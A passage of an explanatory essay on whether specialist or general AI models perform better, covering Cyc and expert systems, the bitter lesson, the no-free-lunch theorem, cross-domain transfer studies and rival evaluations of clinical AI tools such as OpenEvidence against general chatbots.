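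*Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts the project's eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and concludes that it failed. The breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting never came. Cyc did find some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing after learning from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other. Cyc contained the rule that people who sit together know each other, which is the kind of knowledge that MYCIN and XCON lacked. But Cyc's staff still had to interview experts and read documents for each new application, so the bottleneck in acquiring knowledge had at best shrunk.

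The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is kinder, and in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* he credits Lenat as the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work, meaning AI that manipulates explicit, language-like statements. Cyc had four decades and ten times the planned labour, so lack of persistence can't explain its failure.

Lenat and Feigenbaum correctly argued that expert systems needed breadth, but their plan for getting it was wrong. They planned to write the foundations by hand and then let the machine read. Pretraining skips the handwritten stage. In 1987 they had listed this idea, in the form "If only our neural net were big enough," among the field's wishful thoughts.

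### The bitter lesson is about methods

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reaches the opposite conclusion to the knowledge principle. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Computing power hardly seems to change during one research project, so researchers improve their programs by building in what people know. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and over a slightly longer period a simpler method that can use the extra power overtakes these programs.

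Sutton's example from chess is Deep Blue's 1997 victory, which he attributes to massive, deep search. The result dismayed researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. But Deep Blue's team also wrote in a good deal of chess knowledge with help from grandmasters. Ten years before the match, Lenat and Feigenbaum had allowed that a large enough gain in speed might be sufficient by itself for a few special tasks, including beating every human at chess. They regarded such tasks as exceptions, whereas Sutton thinks they show the general pattern.

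Sutton's claim in the essay is about methods, though people sometimes cite it as proof that general models will beat narrow ones. A general method is a procedure that developers can apply to many problems, and it may produce a separate narrow system each time. The game-playing programs that followed Deep Blue were built this way. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero learned without human games. Given only the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess), the same procedure produced a superhuman player by having the program play against itself. MuZero, which followed in 2019, learned to predict the consequences of its moves without being given the rules, and also mastered dozens of Atari video games.

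The method became more general at each step, but Google DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game. AlphaZero's chess network could not play Go any more than Deep Blue could. Decades earlier, EMYCIN had also been a general method for producing narrow systems. A developer can therefore agree with everything in Sutton's essay and still build narrow systems, as the makers of today's chess engines do.

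### How far the comparison with today's specialists goes

A model adapted for tax advice still needs upkeep because it goes out of date when the law changes, much as XCON did when DEC brought out new parts. Its owner also has a problem that DEC didn't have, which is that the adaptation has to start again whenever a new general model is better than the one underneath the product.

Specialists also still risk failing at the edge of their domain, some much more than others. The performance of a domain-trained system can drop sharply there, as an expert system's did, and the Dota 2 program OpenAI Five failed this way when it met unfamiliar strategies. An adapted model, such as a clinical assistant built on a language model, is less prone to this because it keeps the general knowledge that Lenat wanted to put beneath expert systems. This is a problem for the safety proposal, because a strict domain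 restriction would remove that knowledge.

Expert systems such as MYCIN acquired their knowledge differently from AlphaFold. Each of MYCIN's rules took up an expert's time and could contain only what the expert could put into words. AlphaFold is a neural network, which learns patterns from examples, including patterns that no expert has ever stated. The effort of writing rules was a major reason expert systems failed, but it is no reason to expect AlphaFold to fail.

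Expert systems such as MYCIN could display the chain of rules behind their advice, and an expert who disagreed could find the faulty rule and correct it. A neural network's weights contain no such list of rules, so people who want narrow AI because it should be easier to control can't assume that a narrow neural network will be as easy to inspect as MYCIN was.

Learning from data also weakens the knowledge principle as an argument for narrowness. Specific knowledge is as important as Feigenbaum said, but builders in his day had to choose between depth and breadth because every rule cost money. A general model trained on the chemistry and medical literature can have a good deal of both.

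How much this matters depends on how much data the field can supply. AlphaZero could generate its own games, but there is no comparable way to generate new patients with known diagnoses. Once a medical system has learned from all the available records, its developers have to look to other subjects for more data, which helps only if what the system learns from them carries over to medicine.

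## Why would training on other subjects make a model better at one?

A network has a limited number of weights, and any that it uses for Roman history are unavailable for medicine. This is a reason to expect that training on other subjects would not make a model better at medicine, and that a developer who wants the best medical system should train it on medicine alone.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, defend a version of this answer in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They want AI researchers to stop aiming for generality, and think that predicting how proteins fold and doing laundry should be left to separate systems.

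### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues start from the no-free-lunch theorem, a result from the 1990s that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. Resources are also finite, so if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the share for each one approaches zero. Similarly, in evolution, an organism that can live in many environments has traits suited to each but never the best combination for any one. Goldfeder and colleagues expect markets to select AI systems much as evolution selects organisms. Their main example is AlphaFold, whose makers chose its design and training data for a single scientific task.

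The argument about energy works only for an unlimited list of tasks, which nobody plans to train on. But covering many tasks can still require a larger model when the list is finite. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report on a large scientific model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites a finding from machine translation that a model for hundreds of language pairs was 90 times as large as a model for one pair. Separate models for every pair would have been larger in total, which suggests that some of what the network learned applied to more than one language.

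The comparison with organisms is weaker. An animal has only one body, whereas a developer can copy a general model and train each copy further for a different field. Because the copies specialise after the general training, the developer doesn't have to trade breadth for specialisation.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, but warn of negative transfer when tasks require conflicting changes to the same weights. They also note that some large models divide their weights into groups, called experts, and activate only a few groups for each piece of text, which they count as support for specialisation. This may be right, but the experts are parts of a general model, so the design doesn't help someone who wants a system without general abilities.

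They recommend a system that learns new tasks quickly. To build one, they favour self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from raw data without human labels, because a system that will specialise in many different things first needs generic knowledge. Language-model pretraining is the most familiar example, although they doubt that predicting text is the best form of self-supervised learning. They therefore argue for specialising after broad training, and their paper gives much less support to domain-trained systems than its title suggests.

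### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

LeCun had already made this argument on a podcast in December 2025, saying that there is no such thing as general intelligence because even human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis partly agreed, because any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he argued that a general architecture can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and today's large AI models come close to this. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time or memory, and so handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

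Much of this disagreement is about the word "general". *Response to Blake Richards*, an essay on the term AGI, suggests reading it as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", which allows exceptions, rather than as in a general proof, which allows none. Both sides agree that no finite system can be good at everything. But a developer of narrow AI needs to know whether a system that learns medicine and law will be worse at medicine than one that learns only medicine.

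A small example shows why the theorem can't settle that. Suppose a program is told whether it rained on Monday and Tuesday and has to predict Wednesday. If all eight possible records of the three days are equally likely, Wednesday is wet half the time, whatever happened before. A program that predicts the weather will stay the same is therefore right half the time, and so is one that predicts it will change. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) also uses an example with eight equally likely situations and an expected error of one half.

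In that world a meteorologist does no better than a coin toss. The theorem counts against specialists as much as generalists, because the past contains no information about the future.

Forecasting works because real weather comes in spells. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often use the No Free Lunch theorem to argue for concentrating on specific domains, and attributes this mistake to the assumption that all possibilities are equally likely. Wolpert, who proved the original results, describes the equal weighting in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) as a tool for proving other results, not as a claim about the world.

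Goldfeder and colleagues cite the version of the theorem for optimisation, the search for the best of many options. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition a set of problems must meet for the theorem to hold. Each option in a problem has a score, and shuffling the scores among the options must always produce another problem that is in the set and equally likely. In a search for the highest point in a landscape, for example, walking uphill is a sensible method because neighbouring points usually have similar heights. Shuffling the heights at random removes the hills, so walking uphill no longer helps. A collection of real landscapes doesn't contain these shuffled versions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Igel and Toussaint think the problems people care about in practice are also unlikely to meet the condition.

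One way to measure how far real problems are from random ones is to compress them. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data, written *K*, is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. For a string of *n* random binary digits,

$$P(K \le n - k) \le 2^{1-k}$$

so the chance of saving even 20 digits is less than one in 500,000. Real data compress much further than this, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, show. They also took tables of figures on subjects such as advert clicks and flight delays, arranged the numbers as if they were pixels, and gave them to networks designed for pictures. The tables had no spatial structure at all, but the networks still learned to make useful predictions from them. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that most real subjects share a preference for simple patterns, and that neural networks have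 the same preference.

This shows that one design can learn many unrelated subjects, but not that one network should learn them together. AlphaZero, for example, used the same procedure to train separate networks for chess and Go. The no-free-lunch theorem is also about learning procedures, so we can only find out whether training on other subjects helps by measuring it.

### How much ordinary text is worth to a programmer

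The classic measurement dates from 2021, when models were far smaller. At OpenAI, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained language models to predict computer code written in Python. Some models learned from Python alone. Others first learned from ordinary English text and then from Python. For each model of the second kind, the researchers worked out how much additional Python a model of the first kind would have needed to do equally well. This amount, the "effective data transferred", follows a simple formula:

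$$D_T = k \, D_F^{\alpha} \, N^{\beta}$$

*D<sub>F</sub>* is the amount of Python available for training, in characters, and *N* is the number of weights. For transfer from text to Python, the fitted constants are *k* = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, about as much text as a short novel. *N*<sup>β</sup> is then about 774 and *D<sub>F</sub>*<sup>α</sup> about 9.7, so pretraining on text is worth 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or roughly 142 million characters of Python. The same calculation with more Python gives these figures:

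| Python available (characters) | What the text is worth (characters of Python) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 |

The text is worth more in absolute terms as the Python grows, but it grows much more slowly than the Python does. Each tenfold increase in Python cuts the ratio by a factor of between six and seven. (The formula is approximate. Hernandez and colleagues' graph for a single model of this size shows a ratio of about 1,000 in the first case.)

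The table can't reliably be extended much further, because the formula holds only when the model has at most a tenth of the Python it could use well. Beyond that, pretraining can make the model worse. The smallest models, with about a million weights, did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained once they had more than 100 million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, meaning that pretraining leaves the weights in a state that later training can't fully change. They did little tuning in these runs and thought that large models might behave differently.

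Model size has the opposite effect, since a model ten times as large gets about 2.4 times as much out of the same text. The models trained only on Python stopped improving with size once they had exhausted a small dataset, but the pretrained ones kept improving. A developer who trains only on one small field therefore loses the benefits of both a larger model and the other data.

Ordinary web text contains some Python, so part of the apparent transfer might have come from that. To check, Hernandez and colleagues added a little more Python to the text, enough to account for the whole effect. If the Python already there had been the cause, the benefit should have doubled. It increased by a factor of 4.5, so most of the original benefit had come from the English.

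Closer subjects transfer better. When half of the pretraining data was code in other languages, the first ratio in the table rises from 475 to about 1,800 by the same formula. But training on Python itself was still much more effective than training on other programming languages, and Hernandez and colleagues recommend training entirely on the domain of interest where possible. They tested one target subject, on models that only predicted the next piece of text, so the constants don't carry over to medicine or law. The benefit probably still shrinks in those fields as their own data grow.

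### Skills that build on one another

A second mechanism involves the order of learning. People learn to count before they learn algebra, and would struggle to do it the other way round. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested whether networks have the same difficulty in *On the creation of narrow AI*. Tegmark wants countries to build tool AI instead of AGI, but the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to train such tools on their own subject alone.

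Their task uses parity, which is whether a group of binary digits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Each example is a string of 64 digits with four switches in front of it. Every switch has its own group of four digits in the string, whose positions the network has to learn. When only one switch is on, the answer is the parity of its group. When all four are on, the answer is the parity of all sixteen digits in the four groups. The four single-switch tasks are the components, and the task with every switch on is the composite.

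Parity is hard to learn because a network that has found 15 of the 16 digits still guesses correctly only half the time, and there are nearly 500 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64. There are only about 635,000 ways to choose one group of four.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, each from a different random starting point, only on examples of a composite task. None had learned the task after two billion examples. They then trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the composite task and its four components, and 27 learned the composite task, typically within 200 million examples.

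This is probably because the first layer of the network computes the parity of each group and the second layer combines the four results, so the network never has to find sixteen digits at once. Networks with only one hidden layer have less room to split the task this way, and they succeeded less often (19 of 40) and took much longer. They still learned faster than networks trained only on the composite, so the components must also help in some way that doesn't depend on building one skill on another.

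Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is "fairly contrived" and that nobody knows how strong such effects are in real subjects. They mention self-driving cars, which can learn to drive without first training on a large body of text. In most real tasks, partial knowledge also helps. A doctor who has noticed three of four symptoms will diagnose better than one who has noticed none, and a network can improve gradually on examples like that.

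The experiment supports only limited breadth, because the additional data consisted of the composite task's own parts, which a developer could include in a narrow training set. A medical model might similarly need training in arithmetic and plain English but not Roman history. But nobody has a list of medicine's parts. A developer who isn't sure which subjects are prerequisites can include everything, which is roughly what pretraining does, or can try to extract the wanted skill from a general network afterwards.

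Narrow training can also leave a system unable to tell two situations apart. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves this for an idealised language model. The simplest model that predicts its training text as well as possible merges all situations that the text does not distinguish. If a later task depends on the difference between merged situations, the model will make errors, however well it did in training. Lenat and Feigenbaum's factory scheduler, which could not represent a hole in a milling machine, had this defect. Dalla Riva tested the theory only on very small models, trained on translations of works such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

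### What happens when researchers mix fields on purpose

Researchers credit computer code more often than any other subject with improving a model's performance elsewhere. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual reasons: code is logically consistent, less ambiguous than ordinary language and built from smaller parts. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models with about a billion weights whose pretraining data contained different proportions of code. Models trained on a higher proportion of code tended to do better on questions about social situations (a correlation of 0.51 on one test, where 1 would be a perfect match) and, more consistently, worse on two tests of everyday physical sense (−0.94 and −0.77). The suggested reason is that code contains no descriptions of objects falling or spilling. But a higher proportion of code also means a lower proportion of other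 text, which may have lowered the scores on the physical tests. The paper warns that effects in small models may not hold in larger ones.

Reinforcement learning allows cleaner experiments, because a researcher can train copies of one pretrained model on different fields and test each copy on all of them. However, these experiments vary the breadth of training only at the last stage. Every copy has already been pretrained on text about nearly every subject, so none of them is a domain-trained system.

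Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, did this with a version of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that has about 7 billion weights. They used mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Training added | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 |
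| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 |
| Puzzles and code | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 |

Training on mathematics helps with puzzles and vice versa, and training on puzzles helps with code. For building a specialist, the more useful comparison is between training on the target field alone and training on that field plus others. The best mixture beat mathematics alone by about two points and code alone by about one, but every mixture did worse on puzzles than training on puzzles alone. Training on all three fields gave the best overall average, but its puzzle score was 49.7, twelve points below that of the puzzle specialist.

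The largest drop in the table is in code, from 67.5 to 44.9 after training on mathematics and puzzles together. Some of this apparent negative transfer may have little to do with programming skill. In a related run, Li and colleagues trained the model on an arithmetic game, and its score on a set of short programming problems dropped from 70 to 24. A version of the same model that had already learned to follow instructions lost only three points. Scores in these tests depend heavily on the prompt's layout. One copy of the model solved 73% of a set of mathematics problems when the prompt had the same layout as in training, but under 2% when the prompt had a different standard layout, even though its mathematical ability had hardly changed.

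Apparent gains from training on other subjects also deserve suspicion, because they may not show that a skill carried over. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training a smaller Qwen model on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score by 29.1% and its geometry score by 22.3%. Training on games raised its algebra score by 21.8%, although the model did poorly at the games themselves. Since it had barely learned the games, the training probably brought out algebra that it had already learned in pretraining. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which even random or deliberately wrong rewards improved reasoning, strongly in Qwen models and much less in others.

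Cheng and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation. They gathered problems with checkable answers from six fields and trained separate copies of Qwen2.5 on 3,000 problems from each field, and another copy on all 18,000. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training on almost any of the fields, while performance in logic, tables and simulation (predicting what a program will output) improved mainly after training on the same field. The first three fields are common in pretraining data and the other three are rare, so they suggest that reinforcement learning on another field can bring out a skill the model already has but can't easily supply one it lacks. The gains from other fields were also smaller on harder problems, and close to zero on the hardest.

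The mixed training set contained each specialist's 3,000 problems plus 15,000 from the other fields, so comparing the general model with a specialist shows the effect of the additional problems. The general model matched or beat the specialist in every field. This result favors broad training, although the general model had six times as much data to learn from.

Specialists did better at mathematics in another comparison in the same paper. Cheng and colleagues trained a broader model, GURU, on all six fields and tested it against models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics. On a standard mathematics test, the smaller version of GURU scored 77%, while two of the mathematics models scored 81% and 87%. On logic-grid puzzles, GURU scored 39% and the mathematics models about 1%. GURU also had the higher average across all the tests.

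The difficulty of the training problems also matters. When Cheng and colleagues replaced ordinary mathematics problems with difficult ones, the model's score on a hard competition rose by 5.9 points, but its score on easy programming problems fell by 9.2. Its scores on harder programming problems hardly changed. Training on difficult problems in one field may therefore weaken some of a model's simple skills in another.

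Transfer between two subjects also depends on which one the model trains on. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), mathematics helped other subjects most and gained least from them. The paper reports guaranteed minimum accuracy, which is lower than the accuracy itself. Training on mathematics raised this minimum by 25.9 points for general reasoning, while training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered it by four points for mathematics. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, however, mathematics was among the easiest subjects to improve. The two studies used different measures and training methods, and nobody has yet found a pattern of transfer that holds across experiments.

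Training on conversation may help more than training on any of these subjects. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) kept the method and the number of prompts constant and varied only the subject of the prompts and the kind of reward. Rewarding good answers in open-ended chat, as judged by another model, improved conversation and also produced large gains in reasoning and coding. Rewarding correct answers to checkable problems improved reasoning, but conversation improved far less before levelling off. This is a problem for proposals like STEM AI, which would keep models away from human conversation for safety. However, the models in this experiment had already been trained on a great deal of human writing, and a model trained only on equations might respond differently.

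### A general model against a specialist with the same data

Most comparisons between specialist and general models are hard to interpret because the two learned from different data. Shanghai AI Laboratory trained Intern-S1-Pro, a model with a trillion weights, on general material and more than 100 scientific tasks. The laboratory compared it with Biology-Instruction, a specialised model, on 21 tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins. This comparison is easier to interpret because both models learned from the same biological dataset, although the laboratory had rewritten its copy in more fluent language.

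The general model averaged 52.5 and the specialist 39.2. The general model was ahead on 17 tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. It scored 78.1 against 2.6 at predicting how brightly a protein glows, and 72.7 against 19.8 at classifying enzymes by function. Without those two tasks, its average lead falls from 13 points to about 8. The specialist was ahead on four tasks, including predicting how RNA interacts with proteins (74.3 against 58.5) and identifying RNA families (63.1 against 34.5).

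*Intern-S1-Pro* attributes the lead to the model's larger size and stronger general reasoning together, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The improved wording may also have contributed. Isolating the effect of breadth would require training another trillion-weight model on the biology data alone. That model would probably do badly because the field has too little data to train a model that large, just as OpenAI's Python-only models ran out of Python. Size therefore confounds the question of whether chemistry and conversation teach a model biology. It matters less for the question of competition, since only a developer with broad data has much reason to build a network that large.

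Broad ability without practice on DNA sequences was not enough either. Two leading general models of the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 12.0 and 10.2 on the same set of biological tasks, although both beat Intern-S1-Pro by a wide margin at programming and a smaller one at competition mathematics.

The Shanghai team found that mixing scientific records with news and social media risked negative transfer and confused reasoning. To reduce this risk, they turned tables into sentences, varied the wording of instructions, and attached different opening instructions to scientific and general examples so that the model could keep the two apart. The problem would be familiar to Goldfeder and colleagues, but the team could reduce it without building separate models.

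### When breadth helps

The case for breadth is strongest where a field has little data of its own. A hospital studying a rare disease has little data, as in the first row of the Python table, where unrelated text was worth hundreds of times the available data. A company making a Go program can have more data than in the last row, because its program can play against itself as often as the company likes. Fields that can produce data this way have much less to gain from other subjects.

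It is also strong where a skill depends on simpler ones that the field's own examples don't teach separately. Medical records are written for readers who already know English, arithmetic and some anatomy, and seldom explain them. Logic puzzles require less outside knowledge, which may be why Li and colleagues' puzzle specialist beat every model trained on a mixture.

Both benefits require spare capacity. OpenAI's million-weight models performed better without pretraining once they had plenty of Python to train on, and the same may be true today of a tiny model built for a hearing aid. In a large model, the capacity taken up by Roman history makes little difference.

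Drexler expects subjects as distant as celestial mechanics and ancient Greek to have few useful links. Nobody has tested that pair, but English and Python are about as different, and training on English helped a model a great deal when it had little Python data. Drexler's claim is more plausible for services that have ample data. A safety policy that keeps AI systems to one subject would therefore reduce performance least in fields like Go, and most in fields like the study of rare diseases, where people have the least data and might most want the help.

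## Do specialist models still lead in medicine, law and finance?

Doctors who want help from AI can use a general chatbot or a tool made for medicine. OpenEvidence, the best-known medical tool in the United States, answers clinical questions with references to the medical literature. UpToDate Expert AI does much the same using UpToDate, a reference work doctors have relied on for decades. Medicine should suit specialist products, since it has a large literature and customers who care a lot about accuracy. Investors seem to agree. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* puts OpenEvidence's valuation at $12 billion.

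In June 2026, however, Nature Medicine published a study in which general models beat both tools. Later that month, another study, which OpenEvidence helped to run, found the opposite.

### General models against two clinical tools

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) originally compared clinical tools with the general models of that year. The published version used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 instead. Most of the work took place at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group.

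Every system answered 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. The three general models themselves scored each HealthBench answer by majority vote, using a list of criteria written by doctors.

The last test used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT at work. Twelve American clinicians, three per answer, rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. For this test the team added Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results.

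The exam and HealthBench scores below are from TechTarget, and the clinicians' ratings are from the journal's *Peer Review File*.

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
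| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

On MedQA, Claude answered three more of the 500 questions correctly than OpenEvidence. On HealthBench, the general models scored more than 14 points higher than the clinical tools. The clinicians' ratings were closer, but all twelve ranked the general models above the clinical tools. They often disagreed about individual answers (agreement beyond chance was 0.10 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect), although 89 to 95% of their scores were within a point of each other. The overall ranking is therefore more reliable than the score of any one answer.

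OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with an average of 2.84, which the team interpreted as a weakness in communication rather than knowledge. But in optional notes on poor answers, raters mentioned 12 omissions of safety-critical information by OpenEvidence, compared with two to four for each general model. The team sorted these notes into categories only afterwards, and found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts.

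UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the real questions, while the general models and OpenEvidence refused 1 to 3%. Refusing could be a strength in a narrow system, since expert systems like MYCIN had no good way to recognise a case they shouldn't handle. But we can't tell from the refusal rate how many refusals were prudent.

### OpenEvidence's objections

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. One of its complaints was that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models' training data may have included the questions and answers. A reviewer had raised the same point before publication, and the team collected the private hospital questions largely in response. The general models led on those too, so contamination can't explain the whole result.

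UpToDate complained that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the result. The team had released its scoring guide and some example questions, but not all 100. Keeping the questions private keeps them out of models' training data, but it also prevents others from checking the result.

Another complaint was that HealthBench rewards style. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes OpenEvidence's example of an answer that scored 20% worse because it lacked a particular email header. One reviewer also objected that OpenAI had made the test, that one of its models had done all the grading in the original version, and that another had come top. The team brought in graders from three companies and agreed to treat the clinicians' ratings as its main evidence. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak that even those ratings may favour fluent writing. Clear writing does matter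 to busy doctors, but OpenEvidence could improve its writing much more easily than it could fix gaps in medical knowledge.

The team also queried the general models through their programming interfaces but had to use the clinical tools through a web browser, where hidden settings can shorten or reformat an answer. A reviewer suggested matching the length and format of the answers. The team declined because doctors see the format too. That is reasonable for helping a hospital choose a product, but it makes the study a weaker test of the systems' medical knowledge.

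OpenEvidence's most serious allegation was that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest. It says they had asked for access to its programming interface to support a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, who led the research, told Spichak that he stands by the study and that the team disclosed its interests as the hospital and journal required. Kucharski declined to judge the claims that depend on private events. A conflict might have influenced which tests the team chose, but it wouldn't explain why twelve clinicians who didn't know which system they were rating all preferred the general models.

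### The rival study

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June. They recruited 149 doctors in 36 states to judge answers to questions in their own specialty. Each doctor saw two answers side by side, without the systems' names, and chose the better one on five measures. The general models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search.

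The main measure is win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and quality of sources. Ties were common. Against GPT-5.5, for example, OpenEvidence won 45% of the accuracy comparisons and lost about 15%, and the doctors rated the other 40% as equal.

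OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the doctors. None of the researchers works for the company, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, but only 1.2% finished the survey, and they may not be typical. About half of them already had OpenEvidence accounts. Those doctors preferred its answers more strongly, but doctors without accounts also preferred them (+22.6 for accuracy). Brevity probably hurt GPT-5.5's results, since its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons and doctors tended to prefer longer answers. Doctors still preferred OpenEvidence's answer when it was the shorter of the two.

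The two studies used different kinds of question. The clinicians at NYU Langone had chosen to ask a general model, whereas the doctors in Feng and colleagues' study had chosen OpenEvidence. Doctors may already use each system for what it does best. Adam Rodman, a physician who runs AI programmes at a research centre, told Spichak that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a difficult case to a general model. If the doctors in the studies chose in the same way, each study tested the systems on questions that suited the one that won.

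This can't be the full explanation, because Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence won on those too, by 14 points for accuracy. It had lost badly on HealthBench in the Nature Medicine study. Some of the models were newer, but both studies included Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference more likely comes from the judging, since AI models applied fixed criteria in one study and specialists compared whole answers in the other.

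When Feng and colleagues used the three general models to judge the same pairs of answers, the models mostly agreed with the doctors about which system was best but ranked the others quite differently. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers especially favorably. Even when pooled, the models' rankings had almost no correlation with the doctors' (−0.07). This is a reason to trust the clinicians' ratings in the Nature Medicine study more than its HealthBench scores.

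Access may matter too. Feng and colleagues queried OpenEvidence through its programming interface to avoid the web page's formatting problems. OpenEvidence also has agreements with publishers, including those of the New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA, for articles that a general model searching the open web often can't read. When citations weren't displayed, its largest lead was in source quality (+38.8). Some of its advantage could therefore come from its library, and a general model with the same library might do as well, though neither study tested this.

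The published evidence up to June 2026 shows no clear lead for either side on everyday clinical questions. OpenEvidence has since announced a stronger model, Darwin, for difficult cases. In the company's own tests, described in TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Darwin answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly and led on three other tests, including a version of HealthBench. Claude Fable 5 got 99.7% on MedQA, about two questions fewer. Scores this high hardly distinguish between models, and the company has itself criticised the Nature Medicine study for using MedQA.

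A reviewer of the Nature Medicine study pointed out that OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are built on large language models. Their makers don't publish which models they started from or how they trained them, but a system that can take any clinical question in ordinary English has almost certainly learned from much more than medicine. The studies therefore compare general models with adapted models or products limited in scope, and a win for OpenEvidence is weak evidence that a system trained only on medicine could compete.

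### What medical training adds

A fairer way to measure the value of specialising is to compare an adapted model with the general model it started from. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compares Google's Gemma 3 with its medical version, MedGemma, using the same prompts and settings. Each model has about four billion weights. MedGemma answered 53.3% of 1,273 MedQA questions correctly, 6.8 percentage points more than Gemma 3.

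Buskila also tried retrieval, in which software looks up relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. It made no significant difference to either model. In *MedMeta* (2026), by contrast, documents mattered more than medical training. The models had to write the conclusion of a review that combines several medical studies. AI judges rated MedGemma above Gemma when both worked from memory, but its advantage largely disappeared once both had the source material. The results probably differ because MedMeta's documents contained what the models needed, while Buskila's passages were explanations of other exam questions. If so, medical training mostly helps a model recall medical knowledge, and is less useful when a hospital can supply the right papers.

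Larger surveys also find that medical training improves models but doesn't put them ahead of the best general ones. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks. The medical models generally beat the general models they were based on, and Baichuan-M2, a Chinese medical model, beat some much larger general ones. But general models took the first seven places on the tasks with checkable answers. The best medical model, Baichuan M3, came eighth on those tasks and third on open-ended ones. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), medical training raised two small models' scores by 17% and 20%, but Qwen3-8B, a small general model with no medical tuning, had the best average. An adapted model can thus beat its own base and still lose to the next general model, so owners of adapted models in any field have to keep updating them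 to stay ahead.

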